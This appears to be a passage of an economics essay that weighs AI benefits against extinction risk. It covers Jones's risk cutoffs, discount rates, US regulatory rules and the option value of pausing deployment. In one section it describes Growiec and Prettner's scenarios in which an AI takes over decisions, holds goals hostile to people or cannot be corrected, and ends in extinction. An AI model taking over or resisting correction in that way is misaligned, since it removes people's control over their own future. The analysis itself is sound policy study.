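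The cutoff is simple to calculate when $\gamma$ is 2. The effective discount rate is 2%, the sum of 1% for the ordinary discount rate minus the birth rate and 1% for the yearly death rate, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. Living at the utility ceiling of 7 forever would be worth 7/0.02, or 350. Jones's formula subtracts the utility people miss while they are below the ceiling. At 2% growth they miss 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, which leaves 325. At 10% growth they miss 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3, which leaves 341.7. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

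| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption can add at most the missing 8.3, which raises the total to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%. Ordinary 2% growth would already have brought people most of the way to the ceiling on utility. Log utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that unappealing and considers it a reason to prefer a $\gamma$ above 1.

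Longer lives have no such ceiling, because an extra year is worth as much to a rich person as the years before it. If AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, and the present value of the future rises from 50 years to about 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is as good as 50 years for certain, so the longer lives alone justify a risk of about 25%. On Jones's formula with $\gamma$ at 2, the cutoff is 26% if AI halves mortality and leaves growth at 2%. With 10% growth as well, it rises only to 29%.

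Support for a ban therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth. With $\gamma$ at 2, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% would narrowly favour a ban if AI brought only 10% growth, but would firmly oppose one if AI also doubled life expectancy. However, Jones attributes the entire improvement in mortality to AI. If ordinary medicine would eventually have delivered some of it, the baseline is better than he assumes and the cutoff risk for a ban is lower.

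The 10% growth rate is also generous. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that "weak links" delay the large gains, because output depends on many different tasks and the ones that machines cannot yet do hold back the rest. In the simulations in Jones's February 2026 slides, growth eventually explodes, but the acceleration is slow. If AI raised growth to 4% a year instead of 10%, the cutoff would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%. Weak links may also bring the dangers forward, because someone with an AI that is superhuman only at programming could use it to hack a virology lab. In that case, people would face the risk long before they received most of the benefit.

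### Giving the future more weight

In Jones's model, people who care more about the future accept less extinction risk, because they would lose more from extinction, but only if AI does not lengthen lives. Jones reduces the discount rate minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%, which lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55%. With $\gamma$ at 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption then falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. With $\gamma$ at 3, it falls to 0.9%. The cutoff approaches zero as the effective rate does.

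If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. The effective discount rate is then 0.55% without AI, which makes the future worth about 180 years, and 0.05% with AI, which makes it worth 2,000. At a 90% extinction risk, the one-in-ten chance of 2,000 years is worth 200 years on average, which is still more than 180.

This result is fragile because the death rate must stay half a percentage point lower forever, and benefits thousands of years away must count at almost full weight. It also depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant, so that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. To show that endless growth is not essential, he gives another example in which the same number of people are born each year and everyone lives twice as long. The population then settles at double its old size, and a society that adds up everyone's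 utility would accept a 50% risk of extinction.

In both examples, the gain comes from having more people alive at once. If births fell in step with deaths, so that the population followed the same path with or without AI, the effective discount rate would not change and the 29% cutoff would drop back to 4.9%. A person who cares only about living longer, and who discounts the future at 1% a year, would still accept a 29% risk however many others are born. The high cutoffs therefore depend on either the self-interest of people now alive or the view that a larger population is better, and many people who worry about extinction hold neither position.

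### Is a 10% chance of extinction like the death of one person in ten?

In Jones's model, the death of one person in ten is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. With fixed birth and death rates, a population that loses a tenth of its members stays a tenth smaller forever, so the expected loss is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people would object, and that treating extinction as worse could lower the cutoffs.

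Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, explain where the equivalence fails. Let $m$ be a person's yearly chance of dying alone and $M$ the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct. A selfish person gives consumption in year $t$ the weight

$$(1-m)^t(1-M)^t$$

and has no reason to care which of the two is the cause of death. A family whose births exactly replace its deaths gives the same year the weight $(1-M)^t$. Individual deaths no longer matter to the family's total, because children take the place of those who die, but there are no children after extinction. For such a family, a 10% chance of extinction is therefore worse than the loss of a tenth of the population.

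People who come to expect extinction discount the future more heavily, so they have less reason to invest in preventing it. The paper's title refers to this side effect.

### Scenarios in which AI takes over

Growiec and Prettner reach far stricter cutoffs than Jones in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they revised in April 2026. They consider "transformative" AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. Their scenarios branch at four points. Transformative AI arrives with probability $p_1$. If it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions with probability $p_2$. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start with probability $p_3$. If its goals are good at first, they may still turn out to be wrong later, and with probability $p_4$ the AI is not "corrigible", which means that nobody can correct them. The chance of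 doom is then

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

Setting all four probabilities at 50% gives 19%.

In the model, consumption grows rapidly only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions otherwise hold production back. In the baseline, it grows at 30% a year after a takeover, compared with 1.75% a year without one, when AI poses no risk. The assumption that society cannot have the faster growth while people stay in charge is a large part of why the choice between growth and safety is so stark.

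The authors compare the branches with a measure much like Jones's:

$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,M(t)\,\frac{C(t)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma}\,dt$$

Here $M(t)$ is the probability that humanity survives until year $t$, and $C(t)$ is consumption. In the baseline, $\gamma$ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%. A planner who maximises $W$ would build transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction after a takeover was below 0.28%. If extinction was certain but came later, the planner would build it only if extinction was at least 196 years away. If the risk was instead that an AI nobody could correct would kill everyone after 50 years, the probability of that would have to be below about 1.2%.

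These conditions are almost the same. At a 3% discount rate, a loss in 196 years has 0.28% of the weight of a loss today. A loss in 50 years has 22%, and 22% of 1.2% is a little under 0.28%.

If an AI's danger kept growing with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would accept at most a danger too small for the paper's numerical method to detect. The paper's claim that the planner would never build such an AI is therefore slightly too strong. By the same arithmetic as before, the planner would still accept a yearly risk that began at about 0.004% and climbed slowly.

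Hardly anyone who expects AI to take over thinks it would be this safe. Even the paper's most optimistic illustration, loosely matched to the views of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, includes a 1% chance that an AI that took over would have bad goals. Its overall p(doom) is only 0.01% because its probability of a takeover is very low. Someone with those beliefs would not be alarmed about AI in general, but on the baseline figures should still prefer that nobody build a system capable of taking over.

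### Why the two sets of cutoffs differ so much

The curvature of the utility function explains part of the gap. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the highest acceptable one-time risk is 45% with log utility, 0.28% with $\gamma$ at 1.5, and about 0.001% with $\gamma$ at 2. But Jones's cutoff with $\gamma$ at 2 is 4.9%, thousands of times higher, so the two analyses must also differ in some other way that matters.

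The two analyses value a year of life differently. Jones bases the value on what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility at zero for someone who consumes the bare minimum needed to survive. Their tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. That figure is probably in dollars per person, which would make the minimum one dollar a year.

On that scale, with $\gamma$ at 1.5, people today already have 99.5% of the utility that consumption could ever give them. AI can add at most the remaining 0.5%, so almost no risk is worth taking. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for an average American, compared with Kearsley's $611,000.

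If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's paper, the cutoff rises from 0.28% to about 16% with the rest of the baseline unchanged. The results are reported as robust to a wide range of parameters, but this one was not varied. The 0.28% figure should therefore carry little weight in an argument for a ban.

Neither paper has good evidence for $\gamma$ at the levels of wealth that matter. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that mostly lie above 1, but those come from the choices of people with ordinary incomes, and no one has observed how much a person enjoys consuming 55 times the American average. Their formula also uses a single number for both the willingness to take risks and the willingness to accept less now for more later. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest a more general formula that would separate the two.

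### Now or never

Each cutoff for a one-time risk compares building AI now with never building it. A society that could wait would often do better than either. Jones says it may be best to delay AI until nobody can lower the risk any further, and only then apply the cutoffs. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models delays that AI labs use for safety research.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner with log utility would accept a 45% chance of extinction if the only alternative were to do without transformative AI forever. The same planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance. That sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because when consumption grows at 30% a year, losing 87.5% of it puts people about seven years behind. A seven-year delay would be a smaller sacrifice, since people would keep today's consumption while they waited,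 so the planner would also wait at least seven years to avoid a 10% risk. A high cutoff is therefore a reason to reject a permanent ban, but it is little help in deciding whether to pause.

The models also leave out most of the outcomes between paradise and extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people, without considering whether it would have reasons to help them. If some misaligned systems would leave people alive and reasonably well off, the chance of misalignment overstates the chance of extinction. On the other hand, AI could leave humanity alive but permanently powerless, a loss Jones's extinction figures do not cover.

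### Rich and poor

People with different incomes would disagree widely about any single cutoff, because the value of a year of life rises with income. Under Jones's rule, an average American offered 10% growth should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7%. With $\gamma$ at 2, someone who consumes twice as much should accept only 0.8%, and someone who consumes half as much should accept 4%. Log utility narrows the gap, but someone in one of the poorest countries, who consumes a fiftieth as much as the average American, should still accept almost 5%.

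When $\gamma$ is 2, Jones's formula assigns negative utility to anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that they would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly do not see their lives that way. It is reasonable to conclude that the formula, which was fitted to Americans, does not extend to the rest of the world. This is a limitation because the calculation concerns everyone's survival.

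It is also far from certain that poor people would get the growth for which they were risking their lives. Jones assumes the same 10% growth for everyone. The household in Chen's example, which loses a quarter of its consumption in a singularity, should accept no extinction risk for growth. It might accept some for longer life, if it could afford the treatments.

In practice, a handful of executives and political leaders may decide whether to take the risk. By Jones's rule, their wealth should make them unusually cautious. Growiec and Prettner suspect the opposite, based on how such people have lived and talked in public, and add that competition may push them to gamble anyway. A cutoff calculated for an average person cannot show that everyone else would have agreed to the risk.

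## Discounting permanent losses, and the official rules for appraising them

How much the permanence of a harm adds to the case for restricting AI depends on the discount rate. A loss of 1 a year, for ever, has a present value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{(1+r)^t}=\frac{1}{r}$$

A loss of 1 a year forever has a present value of 50 at a discount rate of 2% and about 14 at 7%, both rates that the US government has prescribed at different times. At 7%, the first thirty years make up 87% of the total, so a permanent loss counts as hardly worse than one that ends after thirty years. At 2%, they make up only 45%. Discounting has an even stronger effect on a loss that is far off. A single loss of 1,000 a century from now is worth about 138 today at 2% and about 1 at 7%.

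A high discount rate also shrinks the benefits of AI, so it does not always count against a restriction. Suppose a permanent ban gives up a benefit of $b$ a year to avoid a possible permanent loss of $\ell$ a year. If both streams start at the same time, their present values are $b/r$ and $\ell/r$, and the break-even risk reduction is $b/\ell$ at any rate. In Jones's model, a lower rate even raised the acceptable risk when AI lengthened lives. A pause, however, has a near-term cost and might prevent a permanent loss, so a higher rate raises the risk reduction needed to justify it. If the pause costs 0.5 and the loss is 1 a year, the pause has to cut the risk by 1 percentage point at a 2% rate and by 3.5 points at 7%.

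The discount rate matters more the further away the danger is. The one-year delay costing $600 billion had to cut the risk of extinction by 0.018 percentage points if the danger was immediate. If the danger is ten years away, the required cut is 0.022 points at a 2% discount rate and 0.035 points at 7%, a small difference. If it is a century away, the required cut is 0.13 points at 2% and 15 points at 7%. People who expect the danger within a decade or two can therefore set aside much of the dispute about discounting, at least if they count only people now alive.

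### Impatience and the expectation of being richer

Economists usually break the discount rate into two parts with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who worked out its logic in 1928:

$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

Here $\rho$ is pure impatience, the rate at which people give less weight to satisfaction merely because it comes later. The other part would apply even if people were perfectly patient, because it reflects growth in consumption. If consumption grows at a rate $g$, people in the future will be richer, and an extra dollar will add less to their satisfaction. Utility curvature, $\gamma$, determines how much less. At 2% growth, consumption doubles in 35 years. An extra $100 then adds half as much satisfaction as it would today if $\gamma$ is 1, and a quarter as much if $\gamma$ is 2.

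The choice of inputs can decide the result, as it did in the best-known dispute over climate policy. In a 2006 review for the UK government, Nicholas Stern set impatience at 0.1%, curvature at 1 and growth at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus used figures closer to what people earn on investments and got about 5.5%. A loss of 1,000 a century from now is worth roughly 250 today at Stern's rate and 5 at Nordhaus's.

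For AI, the two parts need to be kept separate because growth may change so much. With impatience at 1% and curvature at 2, growth of 2% gives a discount rate of 5%, but growth of 10% gives 21%. At 21%, hardly anything that happens after twenty years counts. That may be a sensible way to treat income lost by people whom AI has made very rich. It is a bad way to treat their deaths, because wealth reduces the value of an extra dollar to them without reducing the value of their lives. An analyst who multiplies future deaths by today's value of a statistical life and then discounts at 21% is mistakenly treating those deaths as lost income.

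### Why uncertainty lowers the long-run rate

Nobody knows the right discount rate for the next century. The correct procedure is to average the present values that the plausible rates give, which implies a lower discount rate than averaging the rates themselves. Suppose 2% and 7% are equally likely. A loss of 1,000 a century from now has a present value of 138 at 2% and 1 at 7%, for an average of about 70. A single rate of 2.7% would give the same answer, whereas the average rate, 4.5%, would give only 12.

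The effect gets stronger with time. In this example, the equivalent single rate is 4.2% over ten years and 2.2% over 300 years. In the far future, the high-rate case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the equivalent rate approaches the low rate. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument in 1998, and it requires lasting uncertainty about the rate. If the rate jumped between 2% and 7% at random every year, the changes would mostly cancel out over a century and the argument would have little force.

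Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) point out in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis* that the UK and France already use declining discount rates. In the 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising policies, the rate starts at 3.5%, drops to 3% after 30 years and eventually reaches 1%.

The UK Treasury also adds a term for catastrophic risk to the figure for impatience in its discount rate, to allow for events that would wipe out the returns from any policy. This raises the discount rate and so reduces the weight of the future, though Winter and colleagues commend it as a form of risk aversion. The 2022 figure is 1% a year, which taken literally would mean a 63% chance of such an event within a century (the Treasury also has milder disruptions in mind). A fixed term is harmless for most policies, such as a new railway,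 because they don't affect the chance of a catastrophe. But an AI restriction is meant to reduce that chance, so an analysis that keeps the risk fixed inside the discount rate assumes that the restriction fails. The probability of survival has to appear separately, as in Growiec and Prettner's models, so that the policy can change it.

### Things that money cannot replace

In the 1970s, the economists John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher found a reason to discount some losses less than others. One of their cases was a proposal to dam Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon. Electricity has substitutes, and technical progress makes them cheaper, so the dam's advantage over other power stations would shrink each year. The undammed canyon would become more valuable compared with ordinary goods, because nobody could make another one and more people would want to visit wild places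 as they grew richer.

Let $D$ be the dam's benefit in the first year and $k$ the rate at which progress erodes it. Let $P$ be the first-year value of the untouched canyon and $\alpha$ the rate at which that value grows. The present values are

$$\text{dam}=\frac{D}{r+k} \qquad \text{canyon}=\frac{P}{r-\alpha}$$

At a discount rate of 3%, a constant benefit of 1 a year is worth 33. If the canyon's value grows by 1.5% a year, it is worth 67, and if the dam's advantage erodes by 1% a year, it is worth 25. The analyst uses one discount rate throughout, yet the effective rate is 1.5% for the canyon and 4% for the dam. (If $\alpha$ were as high as $r$, the canyon's value would be infinite, so the formula cannot cope with a good whose value grows that fast for ever.)

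This argument applies well to human lives, because people pay more for safety as they get richer. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) grew by 1.5% a year and the discount rate were 3%, the $600 billion delay would have to cut an extinction risk a century away by about 0.08 percentage points to break even, compared with 0.34 points if the VSL stayed the same.

In the Ramsey framework the correction is larger still. Set today's consumption at 1. The money value of a year of life is $u(c)/u'(c)$, and with Jones's utility formula this equals $u(c)\,c^{\gamma}$. Since $c^{\gamma}$ grows at the rate $\gamma g$, discounting gives

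$$e^{-(\rho+\gamma g)t}\;u(c_t)\,e^{\gamma g t} = e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)$$

The discount rate no longer includes a term for growing wealth, only one for impatience. An agency that raises its value of a statistical life (VSL) only as fast as incomes grow offsets $g$ but not $\gamma g$, so it undervalues future lives whenever $\gamma$ is above 1.

Krutilla and Fisher's argument strengthens the case for restricting AI against the extra consumption that AI would bring, but not against its medical benefits. They weighed an irreplaceable canyon against replaceable electricity, whereas an AI restriction can put lives at stake on both sides. If AI would cure diseases, the lives lost to a delay gain value over time just as the lives lost to extinction do. The erosion rate $k$ does apply to the medical benefits, though, if ordinary medicine would gradually have caught up.

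### Do people not yet born count?

So far the loss has counted only harm to people now alive. Whether to include later generations is a moral question, and economists disagree about it as much as philosophers do. Ramsey called discounting something just because it happens later "ethically indefensible", and thought the practice arose "merely from the weakness of the imagination". On this view, pain in 2150 is as bad as pain today, and the only legitimate reason to discount it is that the people concerned may never exist.

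Economists usually reply that zero impatience would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. If every future year counted in full and the years never ended, a permanent gain of one cent a year would justify reducing everyone alive to poverty. Kenneth Arrow concluded that people may reasonably give more weight to themselves and their own generation, as they do to their own children. Shulman and Thornley's point about what voters would accept applies here too.

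Extinction raises a further problem because it prevents future people from existing. Many philosophers hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that a person who is never conceived loses nothing. On this "person-affecting" view, extinction harms only the people it kills. Others count each life worth living that extinction prevents as a loss, and add up those losses.

The person-affecting view has trouble condemning permanent harms short of extinction, such as an unremovable AI-backed tyranny, even though the victims will exist. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or so, the people living under the tyranny would be different individuals from those who would have lived in freedom. As long as their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the policy made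 any of them worse off. Most people find that conclusion unbelievable, which is a reason not to base a cost-benefit test on the strict version of the view.

About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, and extinction would prevent those births. At $10 million per life, this adds $36 trillion a year to the loss counted in the test, beyond the $3,400 trillion for people already alive.

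| Who counts | Rate applied to future births | Loss from extinction | Break-even risk reduction for a $600 billion delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | none needed | $3,400 trillion | 0.018 points |
| Also future births | 7% | $3,900 trillion | 0.015 points |
| Also future births | 2% | $5,200 trillion | 0.012 points |
| Also future births | 0.1% | $39,400 trillion | 0.0015 points |

The last row assumes no impatience and a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction from other causes. At ordinary discount rates, counting people not yet born lowers the required risk reduction by at most a third. They dominate the calculation only when the rate is close to zero. The $10 million is also an assumption, because there are no wage choices from which to estimate the value of a chance of being born.

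### Circular A-4

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out how to appraise federal regulations in Circular A-4. In the original version, issued on 17 September 2003, OMB asks agencies to calculate every result at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The lower rate approximates savers' return, and the higher one the average pre-tax return on private capital. For rules with important effects on later generations, OMB allows an additional calculation at a lower but positive rate. It justifies this both by the argument from uncertainty and on the moral ground that future citizens cannot take part in the decision.

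OMB replaced this text in November 2023. The revision dropped the 7% rate and set a single default rate of 2%, falling gradually to 1.1% for distant effects. It also explained when agencies could count effects outside the United States, according to a summary by Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law. For AI, counting deaths abroad would have mattered more than the change in the discount rate.

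According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules only from January 2025. At the end of that month, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 called for its withdrawal, and OMB reinstated the 2003 text in February. That text is still in force in late 2026. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes how the EPA has been putting the old discount rates back into COBRA, its tool for estimating the health benefits of cleaner air.

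Government-funded safety research falls under a sister document, Circular A-94. In April 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) restored the circular's 1992 text, which sets a standard discount rate of 7% after inflation. That is well above the government's own borrowing rate. For 2026, OMB forecasts an interest rate of 4.1% on thirty-year Treasury bonds before inflation, or about 2% after it if prices rise by 2% a year. The case for 7% is that government action displaces private investment that would have earned more. This has some force for a restriction on AI companies, which invest heavily, but it concerns the cost of the restriction and doesn't justify caring less about distant deaths.

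The 2003 circular says that when some costs are irreversible and waiting would reduce uncertainty, delaying a decision has a value that the agency should count. Its example of an irreversible cost is a sunk investment, such as equipment that a firm buys to comply with a rule. The advice therefore tends to favour delaying regulation, although OMB adds that agencies must also weigh the harm done in the meantime. The 2023 draft made the case against delay more strongly, warning that postponing a rule may be especially costly when the rule protects against irreversible harm.

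The circular's guidance on benefits that nobody can quantify is more useful for AI. For these benefits, agencies should carry out a "threshold" or break-even analysis, like the one for the $600 billion delay. An agency could therefore defend an AI restriction under the current rules without estimating the exact probability of catastrophe. It would still need to work with probabilities, because OMB wants a formal quantitative analysis of the uncertainties for rules with yearly effects above $1 billion, and a $600 billion delay is far above that level.

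Passing the cost-benefit test may not be enough, because Executive Order 14192 also tells agencies to find ten existing rules to repeal for each new one and to keep the total cost of a year's new rules below zero. That total excludes benefits. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* uses the 7% rate to convert all costs to a common year, so an ongoing cost of $200 million starting in 2025 appears as $187 million. An agency that imposed a $600 billion restriction would have to find equal savings elsewhere, however many lives the restriction was likely to save. The order exempts national security rules, and an AI restriction might well qualify as one.

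The health and transport departments still put a money value on lives, so agency practice has changed less than the headlines suggest. When the EPA stopped pricing the health benefits of cleaner air, The New York Times reported that it now valued human life at zero dollars. An article on Mondaq defended the agency, noting that it will still estimate the emissions a rule prevents, and that the Clean Air Act requires it to set pollution standards without weighing industry's costs against a money value for health. This does not answer the worry that benefits without a money value tend to be overlooked when costs have one. But the White House's test rests on executive orders, and Congress could pass a law that restricts AI on other grounds, as it did for air pollution.

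The scope of the requirement is disputed. Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that the required analysis is not useful for a large class of tax and transfer rules, according to *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, November 2026).

### A zero rate for irreversible effects

When OMB asked for comments on its 2023 draft, Winter and colleagues, of the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a discount rate of zero for irreversible effects. They start from the usual justification for discounting, that a resource in hand today can be invested and will grow. At 2%, $100 set aside now becomes more than $700 in a century, enough to compensate someone for a larger loss then. But if a policy destroys the resource, there is nothing left to invest, and no amount of money can bring back an extinct species. They cite William Baumol, who in 1968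 wanted to reserve low discount rates for irreversible losses.

They also asked OMB for instructions on how to recognise irreversible outcomes, since the draft did little more than mention them. One of their examples is the release of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot recall them. They wanted OMB to review any regulation that might raise or lower existential risk, even if its economic effects were too small to trigger a review.

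The premise about compensation is right, but a zero rate does not follow from it. If money cannot replace what is lost, the analyst should give the loss a higher value that rises over time, as Krutilla and Fisher did. At a zero rate, any loss that continues forever becomes infinite, so a rule that reduced its probability by one in a trillion would pass at any cost. The proposal also covers every regulation that changes the probability of irreversible harm, which would include nearly all health and safety rules because death is irreversible. The deaths of patients during an AI pause would count too, so an agency would have to leave both sides of the comparison undiscounted.

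They acknowledge another objection, from Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell, that a zero rate can lead governments to put off protective programmes. If a life saved counts the same in any year while money earns 3%, an agency can save 3% more lives by waiting a year, and the same reasoning applies again the next year. This is less of a problem for extinction, which may happen while the government waits. OMB rejected the zero rate and chose the declining schedule, which is no longer in force.

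The fallback proposal, to lower the discount rate in proportion to how long a regulation's effects last, is much easier to defend. The 2003 circular already permits a modest version of it.

### Two attempts to appraise AI policy

The UK government commissioned one of the few full appraisals of AI regulation, Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023). It compared a new central AI regulator and a set of changes to existing sector rules against a baseline of no further AI-specific regulation. The consultants modelled the effects on the AI market over a decade, including compliance costs, the effect of uncertainty on investment, and the possibility that regulation would make customers trust AI more and so buy more of it.

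Frontier Economics estimated that banning certain AI systems would reduce the value of the market far more than any other measure. It also described bans as the main tool for preventing harm, but found it impossible to quantify the benefits of the harm prevented. Its discussion of those benefits mostly concerned discrimination and the manipulation of consumers, and it mentioned existential risk in a footnote about Elon Musk. The consultants warned readers not to draw conclusions from the numbers alone. They added that the cost estimates may be too low, because other industries rely on AI and the model leaves out research and development.

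A break-even calculation would have made the gap less damaging. Frontier Economics cites a forecast of £30 billion for the UK's AI market in 2025. UK appraisals value preventing a death at roughly £2 million. If a ban wiped out the whole market for a year, it would break even, in a population of 68 million, by cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.02 percentage points. A minister could then judge whether a ban was likely to reduce the risk by that much.

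Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of RAND, the American policy research organisation, took this approach in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (October 2025). They ask what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to an AI disaster to justify the costs, instead of predicting how likely one is. Their subtitle lists industrial accidents, "9/11s" and extinction, and the answer is very different for each. If an AI-caused industrial accident would do $5 billion of damage, a measure that costs $1 billion a year must prevent one every five years to break even (the figures here are illustrative, not RAND's). An attack that killed 3,000 people would cost $30 billion at $10 million a life, so preventing one every thirty years would be enough. At the same value per life, a measure against the extinction of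 340 million Americans would only have to lower the yearly probability by about 1 in 3.4 million.

Those conditions also differ in whether anyone could check them. A regulator could use a few years of accident records to tell whether a rule was preventing industrial accidents at the required rate, but no record could confirm that the yearly chance of extinction had fallen by 1 in 3.4 million. A sceptic could reasonably say that almost any AI regulation would pass such a test on paper.

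Which measures can help also depends on whether the harm is reversible. Emergency response and insurance are worth paying for when survivors and a working economy will remain, but they can't help after extinction, so money to address that risk has to go to prevention or early containment. For lesser disasters, preparation can keep the harm from becoming permanent. In a 2026 RAND paper on AI accidents, Jackson recommends keeping a way to run power grids and other infrastructure without AI, even though the backup is less efficient and costs money to maintain.

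## What it is worth to keep the choice open

A project can have a positive net present value and still be wrong to start now, because starting it later may be better. A house may be worth more to a buyer than its price, but if a surveyor will report on the foundations next week, the buyer should wait for the report before signing. The same is true of an AI system that nobody could withdraw once it was in use. If a year of research would show whether the system was dangerous, deploying it today gives up the chance to refuse it next year, and the usual net present value calculation omits that loss.

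Economists first worked this out for wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied whether to develop a tract that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that when better information about the consequences is coming, a planner who ignores that prospect will develop too readily, even if the planner cares only about expected value and not about risk. Claude Henry published a similar result that year and called it the "irreversibility effect".

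### One period of waiting

Suppose that a government can deploy an AI system now or one period later, and that deployment is permanent. Deploying now yields 10 at once. In the next period the system yields 100 if it is harmless, which has a probability of 90%, and causes a permanent loss of 800 if it is not. Without discounting, the expected value of deploying now is

$$10 + 0.9\times 100 - 0.1\times 800 = 20$$

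Never deploying yields zero, so under the NPV rule the government should deploy. But suppose the government waits one period while researchers find out whether the system is harmless. It gives up the first 10 but has a 90% chance of learning that the system is safe and collecting 100. Otherwise, it refuses the system and loses nothing. Waiting is worth 90, more than four times as much as deploying now.

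A pause can be worthwhile even if it makes the system no safer, provided that somebody uses the time to find out whether the system is safe and the government can still block it.

If the government waits and learns nothing, it faces the same gamble one period later, without the first period's 10. Waiting is then worth 90 − 80 = 10, which is less than deploying at once. Waiting with learning is worth 90. The option value is the difference between waiting with and without learning, or 90 − 10 = 80.

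That 80 is the expected loss that the government avoids by knowing the truth, 10% of 800. The size of the later benefits does not affect it. If a harmless system yielded 1,000 instead of 100, deploying now would be worth 830 and waiting to learn would be worth 900, so waiting would still be better by 70. Enormous future benefits are a weak argument against a short wait if they will be just as large afterwards.

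Waiting means giving up the benefits people would have had in the meantime. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated the rule for businesses: a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the example, waiting gives up a first-period gain of 10 for information worth 80, so the government should wait. If the first-period gain were 90, the government should deploy at once.

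The result also depends on how hard the deployment is to undo. If the government could withdraw a dangerous system for free before it did any harm, deploying now would be worth 100 and waiting only 90. If withdrawal cost 100, the government would have a 10% chance of paying it, an expected cost of 10, so the two options would be equal. At any higher cost, waiting is better. The argument therefore applies to systems that are expensive to remove as well as to those that cannot be removed.

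### The formula for quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher called this gain "quasi-option value", because economists were already using "option value" for something else, related to people's dislike of risk. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, writes it as

$$QOV = V^{l}(0) - V^{p}(0)$$

The zero means the government does not deploy in the first period. $V^{l}(0)$ is the value of that choice when the government expects to learn before deciding again, and $V^{p}(0)$ is its value when the government can postpone the decision but will learn nothing. In the example, $V^{l}(0)$ is 90 and $V^{p}(0)$ is 10.

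Let $B(1,\theta)$ be the second-period result of having the system, $B(0,\theta)$ the result of not having it, and $\theta$ the unknown truth about whether it is harmful. Then

$$QOV = E\big[\max\{B(0,\theta),B(1,\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B(0,\theta)],E[B(1,\theta)]\big\}$$

In the first term the government learns $\theta$ before picking the better option, while in the second it must pick one option for all cases. A government that learns $\theta$ can still ignore it, so the first term is never smaller than the second, and quasi-option value is never negative.

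A positive quasi-option value does not show that waiting is right. Traeger's full rule is to start now only if

$$NPV > QOV + SOV$$

Here $SOV$, the "simple option value", is the gain from being able to start later compared with never starting, even if the government learns nothing in the meantime. In the example it is 10, so the government compares an NPV of 20 with 80 + 10 and waits. Arrow and Fisher wrote that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Irreversibility lowers the action's benefits, which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual.

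Discounting makes waiting less attractive. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0 with equal probability, so investing now has a net present value of 1. An investor who waits to learn the return invests only in the good case, for an expected gain of half of 3, or 1.5. Waiting is still better unless discounting reduces that gain by more than a third.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related idea for firms in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Their "real options" approach treats an opportunity to invest like a financial option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a later date. A firm that invests uses up the option, so the project has to earn enough to make up for losing it. Their option value is the best result for someone who can wait, minus the best result for someone who must choose now or never. In the AI example that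 is 90 − 20, or 70.

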